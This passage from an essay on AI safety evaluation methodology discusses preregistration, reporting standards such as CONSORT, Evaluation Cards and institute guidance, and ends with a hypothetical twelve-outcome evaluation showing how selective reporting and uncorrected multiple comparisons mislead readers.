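| Internal specification | People inside the organization | Colleagues, if anyone | Easily |
| Public registration | Anyone | Usually nobody | Yes, but the registration remains |
| Registered report | The journal, and later its readers | Peer reviewers | Only if the researchers withdraw the paper |

An internal specification, such as the one Zhou and colleagues used for their multilingual refusal tests, still guards against self-deception. It may be the only option when a plan describes dangerous capabilities. A developer can make the specification's date verifiable by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document, and releasing the document later. Any change to the text would produce a different code.

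Registered reports provide the strongest protection. Clayson et al. (2025) examined 92 studies of brain activity and found that 92% of registered reports followed the plan or disclosed every deviation, compared with 60% of unreviewed preregistrations. Registered reports also contain far more non-significant results than ordinary papers, as we would expect if journals no longer select for significant results. But peer review often takes months, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. The format is therefore better suited to lasting questions, such as whether a training method works across many models, than to a decision about one release.

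### Objections to preregistration

Preregistration allows exploratory analysis. The specimen plan has eight exploratory outcomes, which the evaluator may examine however she likes but may not present as confirmed. Some researchers still worry that preregistration discourages exploration, because readers may dismiss anything outside the plan.

Vague plans weaken preregistration. Van den Akker et al. (2023) found similar shares of positive results and similar effect sizes in preregistered and other studies, which suggests that many preregistrations constrain researchers very little. A 2024 study in the *Journal of Political Economy: Microeconomics* found that preregistration reduced p-hacking and publication bias only when researchers also filed a detailed analysis plan. Evaluators can avoid most of the vagueness by testing their analysis code on invented data and then registering the code.

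Rubin objects that a plan no longer controls the false positive rate if researchers are free to adjust it. This is true of the adjusted analysis, but the registered analysis keeps its error rate if the researcher still runs it and reports it alongside the new one, as Gringras did for omission harm.

A researcher can also register several plans privately and publish only the one that works. AsPredicted blocks near-identical submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo, but neither measure would stop someone determined to use several accounts.

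Syed (2025) reports that editors and reviewers generally don't check whether a paper followed its plan, and Goldacre and colleagues needed up to seven hours to check a single trial. Registered code would make this checking faster for AI evaluations, because a reader could run it on the saved scores and compare the output with the paper. Zhu and Wang go further and will leave their results tables empty until an independent program confirms that every planned run is accounted for.

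## What reporting standards ask evaluators to disclose

A registered plan helps readers only if the published results can be matched against it. A reporting standard is a list of what researchers should disclose when they publish a study. Anyone worried about selective reporting can judge such a standard by five questions:

1. Must the evaluator list every outcome she measured?
2. Must she name the primary one?
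3. Must she declare changes to her plan?
4. Must she state how many comparisons she made and how she corrected for them?
5. Must she report the results for every subgroup she examined?

Medicine's main reporting standard asks for almost all of these disclosures. Standards for AI evaluations mostly cover other things, such as model settings and confidence intervals, and an evaluator can follow several of them while leaving out the worst results.

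### CONSORT

CONSORT 2025, published by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, is the current version of a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials. Trialists who follow it list every primary and secondary outcome they planned and define each one exactly. "Blood pressure" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether they measured systolic or diastolic pressure, when they measured it, or whether they compared final values or changes from baseline. "Sycophancy" is similarly vague as an outcome in an AI evaluation.

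Trialists give the result for each of these outcomes in each group, with an effect size and its confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, they give both the absolute and the relative difference. They declare important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcome or analysis, and explain why. They also report any subgroup analyses and label each as planned or added afterwards.

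CONSORT 2025 is weakest on multiplicity, which it treats as a limitation to discuss where relevant. An earlier extension, CONSORT-Outcomes (Butcher, Monsour and colleagues, 2022), goes further: under its 17 items, trialists should describe how they accounted for multiplicity, define every component of a composite outcome, and report the results of all planned outcome analyses or state where to find them. Neither document requires a total number of comparisons, but readers can count them if they have complete lists of analyses.

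CONSORT has no legal force of its own, but journals can require authors to follow it. Goldacre and colleagues checked trials in five journals that endorsed CONSORT, whose 2010 version already covered planned outcomes and later changes, and found undeclared discrepancies in 87% of the trials. Reporting might have been worse without the checklist, but endorsing CONSORT clearly didn't ensure that anyone compared papers with their plans.

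### Trials of people using AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts these demands to trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, such as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Participants in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, wrote the paper's 33 guidelines for a conference workshop. The guidelines are not binding, and the paper describes them as a starting point. It also states that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

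The guidelines are stricter than CONSORT about changes to the plan. Researchers name one primary outcome before the experiment, or a composite outcome and its weights. If they later change the outcome or how they score it, they report both the original and the revised analysis so that readers can see whether the change mattered. Under this rule, the biology trial's report would have given both p-values for cell culture, about 0.04 from the registered test and 0.059 from its replacement.

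Under the guidelines, researchers must also choose categories of harm in advance, measure them the same way in both groups, and report all of them in the main results, whether or not the differences are significant. An evaluator of a safety intervention could treat over-refusal and lost capability as harms under the same rule. The guidelines also say that researchers should choose subgroups in advance, use interaction tests, and keep confirmatory and exploratory analyses separate.

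The guidelines list multiplicity as a threat and give the example of a study that tests 12 outcomes in 4 subgroups, 48 tests in all, without any correction. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce 2.4 false positives on average and at least one 91% of the time. Yet none of the 33 guidelines is about correcting for multiple comparisons. The instruction for new causal claims is instead to use a threshold of 0.005.

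A threshold of 0.005 is what Bonferroni would give for ten tests, but it stays the same however many tests the researchers run. In the example with 48 tests, it lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 91% to 21%, still about four times the usual 5%. It also requires about 70% more data for the same power. A researcher who ran only one planned test would need the extra data too, even though she had no multiple tests to correct for. The guidelines do allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and very large registered studies.

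These guidelines exclude benchmark evaluations, which make up most safety testing. The hypothetical evaluator with twelve outcomes would have to borrow them.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI evaluations of any kind. Each card combines a description of the benchmark, the settings of the run, and details of the model. The team, part of the EvalEval Coalition of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, based the design on 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with people who use the results.

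Each score on a card is identified by up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite it belongs to, the benchmark, the split (a part of the benchmark, such as one subject or language) and the metric. For example, a reader can trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on one split of one version of that test. The same detail would help readers of safety scores, because a "jailbreak score" might be an average over many kinds of attack or the result for the easiest one.

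But Reuel and colleagues made every field on a card optional, because evaluators have rarely adopted long forms that they must fill in by hand. The cards also include only information likely to appear in published documents, and leave plans to linked preregistration systems. If an evaluator measured twelve outcomes and published only five, her card would therefore look complete without mentioning the other seven.

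Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outside evaluators supplied 16.6%. Documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete.

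These figures describe AI benchmarks in general. The team gathered the data mostly with software, so some of the missing details may be in documents that the software didn't read. The audit also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

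### What the safety institutes ask for

Government AI safety institutes belong to an international network, now called the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have published a series of posts on good practice. The one on disclosure comes from ISED, Canada's innovation department. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out proposals, not rules. At a minimum, evaluators should state:

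- the purpose of the evaluation
- the method
- the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflict of interest

Much of what these standards ask for would help readers of safety evaluations. Evaluators who use an LLM judge would publish its version and prompt, and say how far people had checked its scores. A company that tests its customers' models would have to say so.

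The post, though, contains little about the five questions beyond a general preference for transparency. The hypothetical evaluator could explain her purpose, document her judge, add a confidence interval to every score, and still publish only her five significant outcomes.

ISED's advice on confidence intervals is sound, but evaluators who claim that an intervention helps should also give an interval for the difference itself. ISED gives the example of a model that passes 83 of 100 tests, for a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, and notes that a second model that passes 87 may be no better because the two intervals overlap. That is true of those scores, but intervals can also overlap when the difference is significant. If an intervention cuts failures from 60 to 40 out of 500, the interval for the failure rate runs from 9.4% to 15.1% before the intervention and from 5.9% to 10.7% after it. These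 intervals overlap, although the p-value for the difference is 0.035.

| | CONSORT 2025 with its outcomes extension | AI trial guidelines | Evaluation Cards | Institutes' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every measured outcome | All planned outcomes, plus any declared additions | All harms, and other outcomes through CONSORT | Optional | Not requested |
| Primary outcome | Yes | Yes, a single one | Optional | Not requested |
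| Changes to the plan | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with both analyses | Optional, left mainly to preregistration | Not requested |
| Comparisons and correction | The method of correction, but not the count | A stricter threshold, but no guideline on correction | Optional | Not requested |
| Subgroup results | Yes, labelled planned or unplanned | Yes, with interaction tests | Optional, with a place for each split | Not requested |
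| Type of study | Randomised trials | Randomised trials of people using AI | Any AI evaluation | Any AI evaluation |
| Binding | Only if a journal requires it | No | No | No |

The two strict standards are both for trials with human participants, while most safety evaluations fall under the two on the right.

### Anthropic, STREAM, NIST and the European code

Anthropic issued its own recommendations, *Building strong safety evaluations*, on 13 November 2026. Anthropic starts by noting that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests somebody built. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company's three priorities for developers are to define what they want to measure before testing, to validate AI graders against human judgement, and to report uncertainty. Ryan also describes advice to document test settings, but none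 about listing every outcome or counting comparisons. Defining the measure first prevents a developer from changing the scoring rule to suit the results, though outsiders can confirm that the definition came first only if it has a public date.

One of the recommendations indirectly addresses selective reporting. Anthropic advises developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, an earlier Anthropic document for researchers seeking grants, also counts both harm and over-refusal as failures and requires a precise definition of a pass. A developer who reports both rates can't hide the kind of over-refusal that made some training methods look good in Chen and colleagues' study.

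STREAM, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a voluntary standard for the sections of system cards that cover chemical and biological risk. For each test, developers describe the threat it relates to, how they scored it, how hard they tried to get the model to perform, how people did on the same task, and what results would have changed their conclusion. OpenAI's report on o3 did not include the last of these for its biology tests. But the criteria apply to each reported test separately, so a developer could meet them all while omitting a test with inconvenient results.

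The US standards agency NIST has published voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests. Canada's ISED describes its proposals as consistent with that guidance, and also points evaluators to a reporting template from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evaluators in both countries can therefore follow much the same advice, which does not oblige them to publish anything.

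The European Union comes closest to a binding rule. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and they can meet these duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Signatories with the most capable models send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of those models, which describes their evaluations and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, developers can't pick the most flattering transcripts.

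The code does not include the concept of a primary outcome or a rule on correcting for multiple tests. The public sees at most a summary of each report, so outsiders can't measure how well developers comply. The AI Office can ask a developer about a missing outcome only if it knows or suspects that the outcome exists.

### Listing an outcome without publishing its prompts

Complete reporting can conflict with safety, because the prompts from a test on biological weapons might help someone build one. ISED therefore distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more under suitable controls, and the developer gets the full findings, including vulnerabilities, so it can fix them. ISED recommends that evaluators publish how they built and checked a hazardous data set, with descriptive details and perhaps synthetic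 examples, instead of the questions.

An outcome can therefore appear in a public table even if nobody outside ever reads its prompts. For a hypothetical intervention meant to stop a model from helping with pathogens, the public entry might read:

- Outcome: the share of 500 requests about producing a pathogen that receive usable help.
- Result: 30 failures before the intervention and 12 after, a reduction of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.1).
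- Prompts: written in English by three virologists, checked by two others, never published. One synthetic example about a harmless organism is attached.
- Judge: a named model with a private rubric. It agreed with experts on 96% of 150 answers from each version.
- Withheld: prompts, transcripts, the rubric, and results for individual production steps.
- Access: a government institute holds everything on the withheld list.

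Almost none of this helps an attacker, because the overall rate doesn't reveal which steps the model gets right. The entry still shows that subgroup results exist, so readers know someone analyzed the steps separately.

Even the overall rate may sometimes be too sensitive to publish. The evaluator can then keep the row, write "withheld" in place of the number, and state whether the result crossed a threshold set in advance. If a table has eleven results and one "withheld", readers can correct for all twelve tests, whereas without that row they would correct for eleven and have no reason to ask about another.

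Secrecy also keeps test questions out of later models' training data. ISED proposes that evaluators hold back part of each benchmark, probably a large part, because developers can generate new training data from whatever becomes public. It suggests that impartial outside bodies keep the private part, and they could also confirm a developer's score on it.

When outsiders review confidential material, readers need to know who could edit the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a good example in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. They state that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, that it made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions. They also disclose minor changes made after Anthropic's feedback.

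The statement is reassuring about that review but not about reviews in general, because a vetoed review would never be published, and neither would its statement. This is selective reporting of whole reviews rather than of outcomes within a review. Publicly listing every commissioned review before work begins would expose a veto, just as registration exposes an abandoned study.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, for security and commercial reasons, and that it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. An evaluator with that kind of access could check whether a system card lists every test the company ran, and could publish the answer in one sentence without revealing any prompts.

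### One evaluation reported twice

Suppose the evaluator with twelve outcomes is writing her report. Her plan named compliance with harmful requests as the primary outcome and the other eleven as secondary. The plan allowed her to claim a secondary outcome as confirmed only if the primary one improved. Each version of the model answered 500 prompts per outcome. She dropped 4 sycophancy prompts and 13 harmful requests from both versions' results because of broken answers.

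The table gives the complete results. The last column shows what a misleading report would print from the same data.

| Outcome | Failures before and after | Reduction in points (95% interval) | p | p after Holm | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (primary) | 50, 40 | 2.1 (−1.6 to 5.7) | 0.27 | 1 | left out |
| Sycophancy | 64, 36 | 5.6 (1.9 to 9.4) | 0.003 | 0.036 | 44% fewer failures |
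| Jailbreaks | 65, 39 | 5.2 (1.4 to 9.0) | 0.007 | 0.077 | 40% fewer |
| Deception | 62, 38 | 4.8 (1.1 to 8.5) | 0.011 | 0.11 | 39% fewer |
| Reward hacking | 62, 39 | 4.6 (0.9 to 8.3) | 0.016 | 0.14 | 37% fewer |
| Prompt injection | 62, 42 | 4.0 (0.2 to 7.8) | 0.038 | 0.30 | 32% fewer |
| Privacy leaks | 63, 44 | 3.8 (−0.02 to 7.6) | 0.052 | 0.36 | left out |
| Made-up facts | 57, 43 | 2.8 (−0.9 to 6.5) | 0.14 | 0.84 | left out |
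| Overstated confidence | 57, 49 | 1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) | 0.41 | 1 | left out |
| Social bias | 47, 42 | 1.0 (−2.5 to 4.5) | 0.58 | 1 | left out |
| Power seeking | 43, 40 | 0.6 (−2.8 to 4.0) | 0.73 | 1 | left out |
| Over-refusal | 35, 34 | 0.2 (−2.9 to 3.3) | 0.90 | 1 | "no significant increase" |

The misleading abstract needs one sentence:

> The intervention significantly reduced failures on five safety tests, by 32% to 44%, with no significant increase in over-refusal.

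The complete version is longer:

> The intervention did not significantly reduce compliance with harmful requests, the primary outcome (from 10.3% to 8.2%, a reduction of 2.1 percentage points, 95% interval −1.6 to 5.7). Of eleven secondary outcomes, sycophancy fell most (from 12.9% to 7.3%, p = 0.036 after correction for twelve tests). This result needs confirmation on new prompts. The data do not rule out a rise in over-refusal of up to 2.9 percentage points.

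Every number in the misleading sentence is correct, but without the table, a reader can't tell that the test meant to decide the question failed, or that four of the five improvements are no longer significant after correction. The percentages also sound large because they are relative. The "44% fewer" result is a drop of 5.6 percentage points, and following CONSORT's rule that trialists report both relative and absolute figures would make this clear. The statement about over-refusal is true mainly because 500 prompts are too few to detect a modest increase.

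The complete report also needs about four lines of text outside the table. There the evaluator should state that she tested one model, that she analysed no subgroups (if true), how many prompts she dropped and why, and where to find the plan.

The evaluator should also describe her results in terms that match what she measured. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) argues that people should read safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what somebody measured and which claims that supports. For example, a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help a user whose own experiment has failed. The evaluator measured how often a model flattered users on 496 prompts, so she can write that sycophancy fell on that test. She doesn't have enough evidence to call the model "more honest" in her title, since two of her four honesty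 outcomes changed by barely more than noise and a third was no longer significant after correction.
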